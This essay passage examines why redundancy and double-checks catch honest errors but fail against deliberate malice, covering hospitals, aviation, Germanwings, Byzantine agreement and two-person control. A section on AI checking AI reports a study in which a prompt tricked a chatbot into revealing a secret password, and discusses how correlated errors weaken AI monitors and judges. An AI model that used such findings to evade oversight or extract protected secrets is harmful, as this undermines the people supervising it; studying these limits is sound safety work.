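The pairs also checked the wrong things. They double-checked the dose most often (48%), although 95% drew up the right volume. Only 24% double-checked the patient's identity, and 40% of pairs missed the wrong name.

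An emergency department in Hong Kong tried to improve checks by appointing experienced nurses as checkers. Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 nurses for *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care* and heard that interruptions were common and that a designated checker was hard to find at night. Checkers were supposed to have at least five years' experience in emergency care, but three of the 15 checkers interviewed had less. An experienced checker may catch more errors, but the patient has to wait until one is free.

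### People who check less because someone else is checking

A second checker can make the first one less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan calls this "social shirking".

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested whether people also check less carefully when the other checker is a machine. Participants searched images of circuit boards for defects, some working alone and others receiving boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot was quite reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working with the robot found 3.3.

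Both groups searched nearly all of each board and said they had made a real effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that participants working with the robot looked at the boards less attentively. If so, a supervisor who watches checkers or times their work won't notice the problem.

On those five defects, people working alone missed 16% and people working with the robot missed 34%. If a robot misses 10% of all defects, the pair will miss 3.4%, about twice the 1.6% expected from multiplying the robot's miss rate by that of a person working alone. The robot was still useful, because the pair would miss far fewer defects than a person alone.

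A less reliable partner could increase the share of hazards missed. Radpour's researcher misses 20% of hazards when working alone. If relying on the AI raised this to 30%, and the AI also missed 70% of those, 21% would get past both.

Two people don't necessarily monitor automation better than one. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared students who monitored a simulated flight alone with students who did so in pairs. The pairs were just as likely to miss problems that the automation failed to report and to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. Training people about these errors made them less likely to follow wrong advice but no better at catching unreported problems. In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), the researchers also found no benefit from a second person among professional pilots, and training had no effect.

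One explanation is that both people were relying on the same automation, which acts as a common cause. Another is that they relied on each other. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people checked an automatic system less when a partner was also monitoring it, which supports the second explanation. Reliance on the same automation calls for giving the second person a separate source of information, while reliance on each other calls for making each person responsible for a result that somebody can check.

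### Aircraft engines and separately written programs

Aviation regulators require far more reliability than anyone can test. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. In theory, redundancy avoids the need for such long tests. If tests show that one component fails once in 10,000 flights, and a second one can replace it, multiplying their failure rates gives one double failure in 100 million flights.

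Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that this only replaces one problem with another, because the engineers now have to show that the components fail independently. They could test the pair together and count double failures, but that would take as long as the test they were trying to avoid. So in practice they assume independence or argue for it from the design.

In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft left the ash cloud, and it landed safely. In another case, the same maintenance staff refitted the oil lines on all three engines of a Lockheed L-1011 without the rings that prevent leaks. Airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft across wide oceans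 must now use different people for the same maintenance job on each engine.

An extra component can also fail in a way that destroys the rest. Downer imagines a very unreliable aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of disaster is 2.8%, of which about 2% comes from explosions and 0.8% from both engines stopping. With four, it is 3.9%, nearly all from explosions. Boeing used much smaller probabilities to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than with four.

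Downer accepts that airliners usually turn out to be about as safe as regulators predict, but he attributes this mainly to experience with earlier aircraft, which carries over because regulators require new designs to resemble old ones closely. An industry without such a record has to rely much more on the assumption of independence.

An obvious remedy is to use different designs, because identical copies of a program give no protection against a fault in it. On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, the guidance computer shut down when it produced a number too large to handle. The backup ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke up 39 seconds into the flight. With "N-version programming", separate teams write programs for the same task, and the system uses the majority answer.

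In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 such programs without working together. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million test cases.

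Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But in 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 126 such cases, judging by the test statistic that Knight and Leveson report. Some cases were harder, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones, as Eckhardt and Lee's rule predicts.

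The programmers were students and the task was small, so a professional project might have more or fewer shared failures. Separate programs may still be useful. According to Downer, experiments find different designs safer than identical copies, though not as safe as they would be if they failed independently.

### When AI checks AI

AI developers increasingly use one language model to check another, because people are too slow to review everything. How many errors this catches depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

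Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

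That matters to anyone who treats agreement as confirmation. Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly, and a user accepts an answer only if both give it. If their errors are independent and they pick among three wrong options at random, 2% of accepted answers are wrong. Now suppose that they are both wrong on 12% of questions instead of 4%, and that they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In that case, 9% of accepted answers are wrong. (Only the 60% comes from the study.)

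*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Both studies are from 2025 and used models that are now old. If the trend has continued, a stronger checker will make fewer errors but share a larger proportion of them with the model it checks.

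Repeating the same check has a similar limit. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), told a customer-service chatbot to keep a password secret, then used a prompt that tricked it into revealing the password 22% of the time. Six copies of a similar model checked each reply. If at least four approved, the system sent the reply; otherwise, the chatbot wrote a new one.

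Of the 1,000 replies that passed, 3.2% still revealed the password. Watts and Sokol had predicted 2.2% if the checkers were equally likely to approve any bad reply, and 4.2% if some bad replies were more convincing than others. The 95% confidence interval for the observed rate, 2.3% to 4.5%, includes the second prediction but narrowly excludes the first.

The choice of prediction matters much more for very low failure rates. Reducing failures to one in a trillion would cost 41 times as much as using the chatbot without checkers under the simple assumption, and about 160 times as much if some bad replies are more convincing than others. Even the higher figure is hard to believe, because Watts and Sokol based it on 50 sample replies. They prove that failures can become arbitrarily rare only if the checkers approve some safe reply more often than any unsafe one, and they acknowledge that nobody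 can guarantee this. If even one bad reply nearly always convinced the checkers, no number of copies would be enough.

Checkers also reject good answers. In a second task, a model had to solve a maths problem and stick to its answer when challenged. Checkers reduced wrong answers from 62% to 15.6%, but approved only about 73% of good ones. The system had to produce 2,405 answers to get 1,000 accepted, and each accepted answer cost 6.6 times as much as an unchecked one.

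Human checkers have a different problem with AI. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) points out that society designed its checks around the mistakes people make. Casinos rotate dealers because people make more mistakes when they do the same task for too long. Human errors also tend to cluster in subjects a person doesn't know well, and people often admit when they don't know something.

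Schneier and Sanders write that language models' mistakes are spread more evenly across subjects than people's, and that the models sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. A supervisor who finds three correct calculations in an accountant's report can reasonably trust the fourth, but the same spot check would be weaker evidence that a language model's report is correct. Their essay gives examples rather than measurements, and models have improved since they wrote it.

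Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different ways and combining the answers, a process that a person wouldn't have the patience for. This removes mistakes that vary between attempts but not those the model makes every time. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a different model will often make those consistent mistakes too.

### When a second check is worth its delay

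In Westbrook and colleagues' study, each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If double-checks prevent 0.86 errors per 1,000 doses, as in the Australian trial, preventing one error takes about 124 hours. Koyama and colleagues cite estimates that 1% to 4% of such errors cause harm, so preventing one case of harm would take roughly 3,000 to 12,000 hours. The figures come from different hospitals, and the trial probably undercounted errors, so the true time could be much lower.

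For a dangerous drug, the calculation is very different. Suppose that one dose in 200 is wrong enough to cause serious harm, and that an independent check catches 60% of these errors. Then 1,000 checks prevent three cases of serious harm, with about 36 hours of checking for each one. This supports the position of the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* accepts that good studies are lacking but defends the judicious use of independent checks. Zhao and colleagues similarly recommend reserving mandatory checks for higher-risk situations.

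A second check also adds little if it is much weaker than the first. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, the automatic check blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while human testers rejected 13.6%. If a person reviewed the commands the automatic check let through, and the person's misses were independent of the check's, the person would catch only 1.5 more of every 100 dangerous commands. The person could add more by catching a different kind of error, such as a harmless-looking command that does something the user never wanted.

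The best second check therefore often uses a different source of information. A barcode scanner can detect that a drug is meant for another patient, however tired the nurse is, but it can't detect that the doctor ordered the wrong dose. A pharmacist who knows the patient's weight might catch that error. Downer gives the example of naval navigators who compare a satellite position with bearings to landmarks on shore. A fault in the satellite receiver won't affect the bearings, though fog could hide the landmarks.

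The timing of a second check depends on how quickly an error does harm. If a wrong dose acts within seconds, a second nurse has to check it before the injection. If the drug runs slowly for days, treatment can start at once and a nurse can check the pump soon afterwards, as long as any overdose delivered by then would still be harmless or treatable. In an emergency, waiting six minutes for a colleague may be more dangerous than the error the colleague might find.

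A hospital can plant errors in simulations, as Hannou and colleagues did, to find out what its own double-checks catch. It should also test nurses working alone on the same errors to see how many more a second nurse catches.

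## Why do slack, redundancy and double-checking fail against deliberate malice?

Slack, redundancy and double-checks work against honest errors because people don't plan their mistakes around these protections. A nurse may miss a decimal point whether or not a colleague is there to catch it, but someone who wants to do harm can wait until the colleague is away. A protection that stops nearly every error may therefore stop few deliberate acts. Many of these protections still make deliberate harm more difficult, though, and engineers can adapt some of them to work against malice.

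### Choosing the gap

The argument has five steps:

1. Honest errors are spread over easy and hard cases, busy and quiet hours, and careful and careless checkers.
2. An overseer can therefore measure how often each check misses an error and, if the misses are independent, multiply the miss rates.
3. A malicious actor chooses the time, the place and the kind of act that the checks are most likely to miss.
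4. The actor may also be one of the checkers, or may recruit one.
5. The average miss rate then says little about the actor's chances, which depend on the weakest point that the actor can find.

In the earlier example of easy and hard errors, two checkers together missed only 6.8% of all errors, although each missed 82% of the hard ones. A saboteur who knows which errors are hard will commit only those, and will get past both checkers 67% of the time (0.82 × 0.82). If the saboteur is one of the checkers, only the other can object, and the success rate rises to 82%. If both checkers are colluding, it is 100%.

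Random sampling has a similar weakness. Suppose an auditor checks a random 10% of a hospital's drug records and recognises every false entry she sees. If the staff make 20 honest errors, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰). One may be enough, because the hospital can then look for others like it. But if a nurse falsifies a single record to hide a theft, the auditor has only a 10% chance of finding it. If the nurse can predict the sample, perhaps because the auditor always picks Mondays, the nurse can falsify a record outside it and reduce that chance to zero.

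A nurse who steals every week loses most of this advantage. After 20 false entries, the auditor again has an 88% chance of having found at least one, as long as the nurse can't predict which entries will be sampled. Auditing therefore protects least against harm that takes only a single act.

The inspection schedule that works best against accidental faults can be the worst against sabotage. Suppose a supervisor inspects a machine every five days, and a fault takes four days to do harm. A fault that starts at a random time has a 20% chance of going four days without an inspection, but a saboteur who starts just after the supervisor leaves always has four days before the next one. If the supervisor instead came at random times, averaging one visit every five days, the chance of going four days without a visit would be 45% in both cases. That is more than double the original risk from accidental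 faults, but less than half the original risk from sabotage.

Slack gives more time to a person who intends harm as well as to the people who could stop them. In the pump example, limiting the rate to 25 millilitres an hour gave colleagues two hours instead of one to notice a mistake. A nurse who intends harm can use the extra hour to silence the alarm or tell a colleague that the doctor has changed the order. A bin that keeps deleted files for 30 days protects against accidental deletion, but a saboteur can empty the bin.

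### Three generals and one traitor

Computer scientists have worked out how much more redundancy a system needs when some of its parts may give deceptive answers. When faulty computers just give wrong answers, outvoting f of them takes f + 1 working ones, so the system needs 2f + 1 in total, or three to tolerate one fault.

Engineers generally assumed that three computers were always enough to tolerate one fault, until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved otherwise. A vote works only if the good computers start from the same information, and a faulty part can send different information to each of them. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) presented this as a story about army generals who communicate by messenger.

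A commander orders two lieutenants to attack or to retreat. One of the three may be a traitor, and nobody knows which. The generals need a rule that meets two conditions. Loyal lieutenants must always do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his order. No such rule exists, for the following reason:

1. Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. The second lieutenant is a traitor and tells the first, "He said retreat." The first lieutenant must attack, because he has to obey a loyal commander.
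2. Now suppose the commander is the traitor. He tells the first lieutenant to attack and the second to retreat. The second lieutenant truthfully tells the first, "He said retreat."
3. The first lieutenant has heard exactly the same messages in both cases. He can't tell them apart, so he must attack in the second case too.
4. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must obey the order he received, so he retreats.
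5. Two loyal lieutenants have now done different things, which breaks the first condition.

Four generals can cope with one traitor if the three lieutenants tell one another what order they received and each follows the majority. If a lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true reports against one false one. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

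The result extends to larger groups. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three generals could cope with one, because each of the three could simulate two of the six. Since three can't do it, neither can six. In general, coping with f traitors takes 3f + 1 generals.

Signatures make the problem easier, allowing three generals to cope with one traitor. If nobody can forge or alter a loyal general's signed message, a commander who signs two different orders exposes himself as soon as the lieutenants compare them.

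| How the faulty parties behave | Parties needed if f are faulty | For one | For two |
|---|---|---|---|
| They stop answering but never answer wrongly | f + 1 | 2 | 3 |
| They answer wrongly, but tell everyone the same thing | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| They may tell different parties different things | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |
| The same, but all messages carry signatures | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |

The last row uses the figure for Pease and colleagues' result. Lamport and colleagues prove that if messages are signed, loyal generals can agree on a commander's order no matter how many traitors there are. The figures presumably differ because loyal generals need a majority to outvote the traitors about what to do, but not to agree on one order.

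The rows also rest on different assumptions. The simple vote in the second row assumes that all good computers receive the same input. The third row drops that assumption but requires that messages arrive unaltered, that the receiver knows who sent them, and that somebody notices when one is missing. The fourth row adds signatures that nobody can forge.

Redundancy can work against malice, because protection against f liars takes only f more parties than protection against f honest failures. Some honest faults also have the same effect as a lie. Lamport and colleagues point out that a broken input device can send a weak signal that some computers read as 0 and others as 1.

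But the proofs take the number of traitors, f, as given. An engineer can estimate from failure records how often two computers will break down together, but the number of traitors depends on how hard an attacker tries to compromise them. If all the computers run the same software, an attacker who finds one way in can take over every copy. In a system of four computers, f is then four rather than one, and adding more copies doesn't help.

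### More guards, more possible insiders

After the 11 September 2001 attacks, experts urged the US Congress to add guards and patrols at nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan, who described social shirking, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make these facilities less secure. He gave three reasons, which the design researcher Don Norman summarises in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004).

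The first reason is common-cause failure, such as when an insider switches off the alarm that all the guards rely on. Each new guard also learns the routines and receives keys, and so could be that insider.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how extra guards could make theft more likely. Suppose outsiders attack a store of nuclear material in 1% of years, and each guard independently has a 50% chance of stopping them. Each guard also has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of helping thieves, and thieves with a guard's help always succeed. With two guards, the yearly risk of a theft is about 0.27%. With six it falls to 0.08%, but with twenty it rises to 0.20%, nearly all of it from insiders.

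The result depends on assuming that nobody can stop an insider. If each of the other guards had a 50% chance of stopping a disloyal colleague, the risk would be only 0.02% with six guards and close to zero with twenty. More guards therefore help if they can watch one another as well as outsiders.

Sagan's second reason is shirking. People check less carefully when somebody else is also checking, as happened in the circuit-board experiment. Norman's example is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. He suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to catch the error. One crash can't show this, since the same reviewers may have caught many other errors. But shirking clearly helps a thief if each of six guards assumes that another has searched the van.

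The third reason is overcompensation, where people take more risks when they feel safer. Norman's example is staff who run a machine past its first limit because they expect a backup to catch any problem. Managers of a nuclear store might keep more material in one place because it has more guards.

A fourth problem, according to Norman, is that the most dedicated workers defeat protections that slow them down. They prop locked doors open with wastebaskets and write down passwords too long to remember. These violations are honest, but a malicious person can also use the open door.

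Researchers disagreed about how much Sagan's argument about redundancy matters for nuclear security. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that it is wrong to treat guards like technical components that don't affect one another, and thinks the same problem arises wherever managers decide how many people to assign to a critical task. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, replies that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security and recommends a risk-based approach. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, though a simulation can show only that extra guards might backfire, not how often they do in practice.

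### Germanwings flight 9525

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf deliberately crashed it into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report of the French air accident investigators, describes how he got past a second pilot, a locked door and a system of medical checks. He was seriously ill, with a mental disorder that included psychotic symptoms, so "malicious" here means only that he planned around the protections and implies no judgement about how much he was to blame.

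| Time left before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 min 42 s | The captain leaves the cockpit |
| 10 min 13 s | The co-pilot sets the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, and the aircraft starts to descend from 38,000 |
| 7 min 19 s | An air traffic controller asks which altitude the crew has clearance for, and gets no answer |
| 6 min 35 s | Somebody outside requests access to the cockpit |
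| 5 min 34 s | Somebody knocks on the door |
| 1 min 36 s | The first of five violent blows hits the door |
| 25 s | The ground-proximity alarm sounds |
| 0 | The aircraft hits the mountain |

The detection delay was short. The controller questioned the descent within three minutes, and somebody tried to enter the cockpit within four. The remaining six or seven minutes would probably have been enough for the captain to take over from a co-pilot who had fainted. But the captain was locked out of the cockpit, so the slack did not help.

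Regulators had required reinforced cockpit doors after the 2001 attacks. The American team that reviewed the designs considered the added safety risks small compared with the risk of another hijacking. The team also allowed for the possibility that both pilots might be incapacitated. On this aircraft, somebody outside could enter an emergency code, which sounded a buzzer in the cockpit for 15 seconds. If nobody inside responded, the door unlocked for five seconds.

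A conscious pilot could refuse entry by moving a switch to "lock", which also disabled the keypad for five minutes at a time. This protects the cockpit if a hijacker has forced a flight attendant to reveal the code. The design therefore handles an unconscious pilot and a hijacker outside the cockpit, but it gives a malicious pilot inside complete control of the door.

The co-pilot may have rehearsed the crash on the flight to Barcelona that morning. While the captain was out of the cockpit for about four and a half minutes, the co-pilot repeatedly set the target altitude to 100 feet. The aircraft was already descending on the controllers' instructions, and he settled on a normal altitude 16 seconds before the captain returned. The aircraft transmitted these settings, but French controllers' screens did not display them at the time. Neither the captain nor the controllers could therefore see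 this sign of danger, two hours before the crash.

The medical checks depended heavily on honesty. The co-pilot had suffered from severe depression in 2008 and 2009, and his medical certificate would become invalid if it returned. Symptoms reappeared in December 2014. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the aviation authorities, and he did not pass on all his sick notes to the airline. BEA thinks he probably feared losing his right to fly. He flew dozens of times in those months, and none of the colleagues investigators interviewed had been worried about his behaviour.

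### A second pilot and a two-person rule

The medical limits for pilots allow a 1% yearly chance of incapacitation because few cases happen at a critical moment and the second pilot can nearly always take over.

BEA points out that this doesn't work for a pilot whose mental disorder leads to deliberate acts. A pilot who wants to crash can choose the moment and wait for the second pilot to leave, so neither assumption holds. BEA wants the limit for such disorders to be at least 100 times stricter, or 0.01%, but even that may be too lenient. The current limit is based on only one incapacitation in 1,000 being fatal. If nearly every attempt succeeded, the limit would have to be about 1,000 times stricter to keep the risk the same.

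Earlier cases show the difference between illness and intent. Excluding terrorism, the BEA found 12 accidents and incidents since 1980 in which a crew member deliberately crashed the aircraft or may have done so, or in which a mental disorder affected the safety of the flight. In five of them, a pilot or flight attendant became confused, aggressive or severely anxious, and the rest of the crew landed the aircraft safely. On a JetBlue flight in 2012, the disturbed captain left the cockpit, which put the locked door between him and the controls. He tried to get back in with his code, but passengers restrained him.

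Deliberate crashes were much harder to stop, even with a second pilot present. In 1982, the captain of a Japan Airlines DC-8 pushed the control column forward just before landing, and the co-pilot pulled on it but could not raise the nose. In 1994, a Royal Air Maroc captain flew into the ground with his co-pilot beside him. In a 2013 Mozambican crash, however, the captain was alone in the cockpit, and the recording captured repeated knocking and attempts to enter.

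Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, or take equivalent measures. When one pilot goes to the toilet, a flight attendant comes in, who isn't expected to fly but can open the door. In July 2015, an EASA task force recommended keeping the rule and reviewing it after a year.

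The two-person cockpit rule might well have helped on flight 9525, where there were more than six minutes to let the captain back in. But the co-pilot could have overpowered the flight attendant or chosen another plan. The crashes in 1982 and 1994 suggest that another person in the cockpit isn't enough if a malicious pilot acts close to the ground or is willing to fight.

The objection to the rule resembles Sagan's point about guards. Germanwings employed about 780 pilots and 972 cabin crew, so the rule gave a regular cockpit role to a group larger than the pilots. Germany's pilots' union thought the risks outweighed any security gain, according to The Express Tribune (2016). However, cabin crew already visited the cockpit (one had done so on flight 9525 15 minutes before the descent), and EASA knew of no incident caused by their presence. A German government task force concluded that the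 rule increased safety, although the unions for pilots and flight attendants suggested abolishing it.

In 2016, EASA loosened its recommendation and let airlines decide whether to keep the rule based on their own risk assessments. Lufthansa's airlines, including Germanwings, dropped it in 2017. Deliberate crashes are so rare that a few years without one could not have shown whether the rule worked. The airlines therefore had to base their decision on what they thought a malicious pilot, flight attendant or hijacker might do.

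### Adapting protections against error

Even a protection that isn't adapted to malice can make a malicious act harder or riskier. If staff can't override a drug pump's dose limit, a poisoner can't use the pump to give a massive overdose, but can still inject the drug by hand. If two people have to approve a payment, a thief needs a convincing forgery or an accomplice, who might talk.

Checks can also deter people. Suppose a nurse could sell a stolen drug for $500, and losing her job and licence would cost her $100,000. A 10% chance of being caught then costs her $10,000 on average, so a random check that would usually miss the theft may still prevent it. But this won't deter someone who expects to die in the act, or who is confident of predicting what will be checked.

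Engineers can go further and redesign a protection. In *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, a French paper on computers that control trains and other dangerous systems, Schön (2010) argues that techniques against accidents and against attacks are closely related. Some only need to be applied more strictly, while others need to be extended.

Schön's best example is the check number that a computer calculates from a message and attaches to it. If interference changes either one, the two no longer match. This works well against accidents but fails against an attacker, who can write a false message and calculate the right number for it. The remedy is to include a secret key, shared by sender and receiver, in the calculation. An attacker without the key can't produce a valid number, so the same check now covers both accidental and deliberate changes.

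A signature protects against malice only if its secret key is hard to work out. Lamport and colleagues describe a simple signature that is good enough for random faults. The sender multiplies the message, written as a number, by a secret odd number (the key) and keeps the remainder after dividing by a power of two. With a key of 7 and a divisor of 16, the message 3 gets the signature 5 (21 − 16). With much larger numbers, a faulty computer will almost never produce a valid signature by chance. But anyone who sees the message 3 with the signature 5 can work out that the key is 7 and then sign whatever they like. Lamport and colleagues therefore treat protection against a malicious sender as a problem for cryptography.

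Attacks on such links have happened. In January 2008, a 14-year-old boy in Łódź, Poland, derailed a tram by switching the points with a converted television remote control, injuring 12 people. He had first broken into the tram depot and stolen equipment and documents. Requiring a secret key in each signal would have made his remote control useless, unless he had also found the key at the depot.

Checks on a system's own developers are harder to adapt. A programmer could hide code that does harm when it receives a secret signal. Schön thinks the best protection is a separate team that tests every branch of the program. The testers have to be recruited separately from the programmers and work independently of them, because otherwise one conspirator could write the code and another could pretend not to find it. Even then, both teams usually work from the same specification. Running code also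 doesn't always reveal its purpose, so Schön may be too optimistic about what testers would find.

The N-version programming described earlier would also offer some protection against an infiltrator if the same condition about recruitment were met, but Schön doesn't recommend it, partly because of its cost.

Protections against error therefore don't always fail against malice. They keep much of their value against an outsider without the key, or a thief who has to act many times, can't predict the checks and fears being found out. They lose most of it against an insider, such as the Germanwings co-pilot, who knows the checks, needs to succeed only once and doesn't care what happens afterwards.

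A success rate measured on honest errors doesn't carry over to malice. If a hospital plants errors as a test and its nurses catch 99% of them, the hospital still doesn't know how many deliberate overdoses they would catch. To find out, it would need someone who knows the nurses' routines to try to get a simulated overdose past them.

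## What does protect against a malicious insider?

The most direct protection against a malicious insider is to arrange the work so that nobody can do serious harm alone. Where that would be too slow or expensive, an organisation can limit what each person can reach, inspect at unpredictable times and make it easy for colleagues to report suspicions. All of these measures can fail, often because insiders work together or staff stop following the rules, and they also take up honest people's time.

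### Two-person control

Under two-person control, neither person can carry out the action alone. For example, a vault with two locks stays shut until both keyholders arrive. An ordinary double-check is weaker, because a nurse who skips it can still start the pump.

This rule is much older than the nuclear missiles many people associate it with. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history published by the American weapons laboratory Sandia, traces it to at least 1855, when a British railway carried gold towards Paris in safes with two locks. The railway meant to keep the two keys apart during the journey. A thief obtained a wax impression of one key from an employee, copied the other from an unlocked cupboard and took some of the gold. Officials in France noticed on arrival that the weights were wrong, but nobody knew who was responsible until the thief confessed 16 months later.

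In 1904, a committee of American bankers recommended that two people be present whenever staff opened or closed a vault. Its main concern was liability. If a customer claimed that something was missing from a safe-deposit box, a bank whose staff couldn't open the box alone was in a better position to defend itself.

The second person also has to be able to recognise a wrong act. Pedersen cites a military biosecurity paper that calls for two people of equal experience, training and qualification. Under the two-person cockpit rule, a flight attendant could open the door for the captain but probably couldn't tell whether the co-pilot had set a dangerous altitude.

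In 1962, US warships were dropping practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, and its captain thought war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, three senior officers had to agree. They could judge the situation for themselves, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The captain was mistaken rather than malicious, so the rule can also protect against honest error.

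Pedersen also describes an experimental computer system in which two administrators must separately make the same change before it takes effect. This is stricter than having the second administrator approve the first one's change, which is only a primed check. In a test, users tried to plant a hidden way into the system. They all chose different methods, so no two changes matched and the system caught every one. The drawbacks are that all the work has to be done twice and that two administrators who agreed on a method beforehand would still get through.

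Criminals can also force both people to cooperate. At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near London in 1983, two guards held keys to the vault and each knew part of the combination. An employee told the robbers who the two guards were. The robbers poured a flammable liquid over both guards, threatened their lives and left with three tons of gold. In 2004, robbers held the families of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast hostage, and the officials let them take £26.5 million. Two-person control meant the robbers had to threaten two people instead of one, which was little harder for an armed gang.

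Habit can defeat the rule even when no criminal is involved. In 2007, the US Air Force mistakenly flew six live nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and they were missing for 36 hours. Anderson points out that five independent checks that each miss one error in ten should together miss only one in 100,000. But the ground crew didn't look through the missiles' glass portholes, nobody at the control centre looked up the identification numbers, and the navigator didn't look at the wing with the live missiles. The airmen had replaced the official procedure with their own informal checklist. A thief would have faced the same neglected checks that day.

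### Any three of five

Requiring two particular people also means work stops when one of them is ill, and a malicious person can block it by refusing to take part. A more flexible rule lets any two of three people act, or any three of five. This is awkward to arrange with a physical safe, but in 1979 the cryptographers Adi Shamir and George Blakley independently found ways to do it with a secret code.

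If the code is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it, we can make 7 the starting height of a line that rises by 3 with each step. The first person receives the height after one step (10), the second the height after two (13) and the third the height after three (16). Any two of these points determine the line and its starting height. A line through a single point could have started at any height, so one person learns nothing about the code. To require three people, we can replace the line with a curve that takes three points to determine.

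The table shows how such rules compare if each person has a 1% chance of being malicious and a 10% chance of being unreachable when needed. (Both figures are invented.)

| Who has to act | Chance that malicious people can act without anyone else | Chance that too few people are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1% | 10% |
| Both of two people | 0.01% | 19% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
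| Any three of five | 0.001% | 0.9% |

Requiring three of five people to act together is better than relying on one person in both respects. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's address system, divides a recovery key among seven people, any five of whom can restore it. But the calculation assumes that people turn malicious independently. If one insider recruits friends, or a gang kidnaps several keyholders' families, the true risk is much higher.

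### Separate duties and small permissions

Most organisations can't assign two people to every task, but they can divide a process so that one clerk orders supplies, another confirms the delivery and a third pays the bill. This is called separation of duties. Although each clerk works alone, someone who wants to pay a false invoice needs an accomplice or a convincing forgery.

San Francisco had too little separation of duties in 2008. A single administrator held all the passwords to the city's computer network, locked everyone else out, and at first refused to hand them over even from jail.

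An organisation can also limit how much damage each person can do before anyone notices. If a clerk can pay out at most $5,000 a month without a second signature and a fraud lasts a year, the loss can't exceed $60,000. Halving the limit reduces this maximum loss as much as halving the detection delay would, and may be much easier.

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators, covers 2,402 cases of people defrauding their employers. Two or more people colluded in 49% of the cases, and separation of duties is weakest against collusion. The median loss was $55,000 when one person acted alone and $324,000 when three or more people colluded. In 19% of cases, the investigator thought the main weakness was that somebody had overridden an existing control.

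Managers can override controls most easily and can reach more money. The median fraud by an owner or executive cost $475,000 and lasted 23 months, compared with $50,000 and eight months for an ordinary employee. If an organisation separates its clerks' duties but lets the director waive the rules, its controls don't cover the people who could do the most damage.

### Inspections that an insider can't predict

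Game theorists study inspection as a contest between an inspector and someone who might cheat. Suppose a pharmacy worker could steal $500 worth of drugs in any week. If an inspector checks the stock that week, she finds the theft, and the worker gains nothing and loses $9,500 in wages. If she inspects with probability p, then:

worker's average gain from stealing = (1 − p) × 500 − p × 9,500 = 500 − 10,000 × p

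The gain is zero when p is 5%. An inspector who checks in a random 6% of weeks, about three a year, therefore makes stealing unprofitable on average, although she would miss 94% of thefts. She should choose the weeks with a random number generator, because people who try to be unpredictable often fall into patterns.

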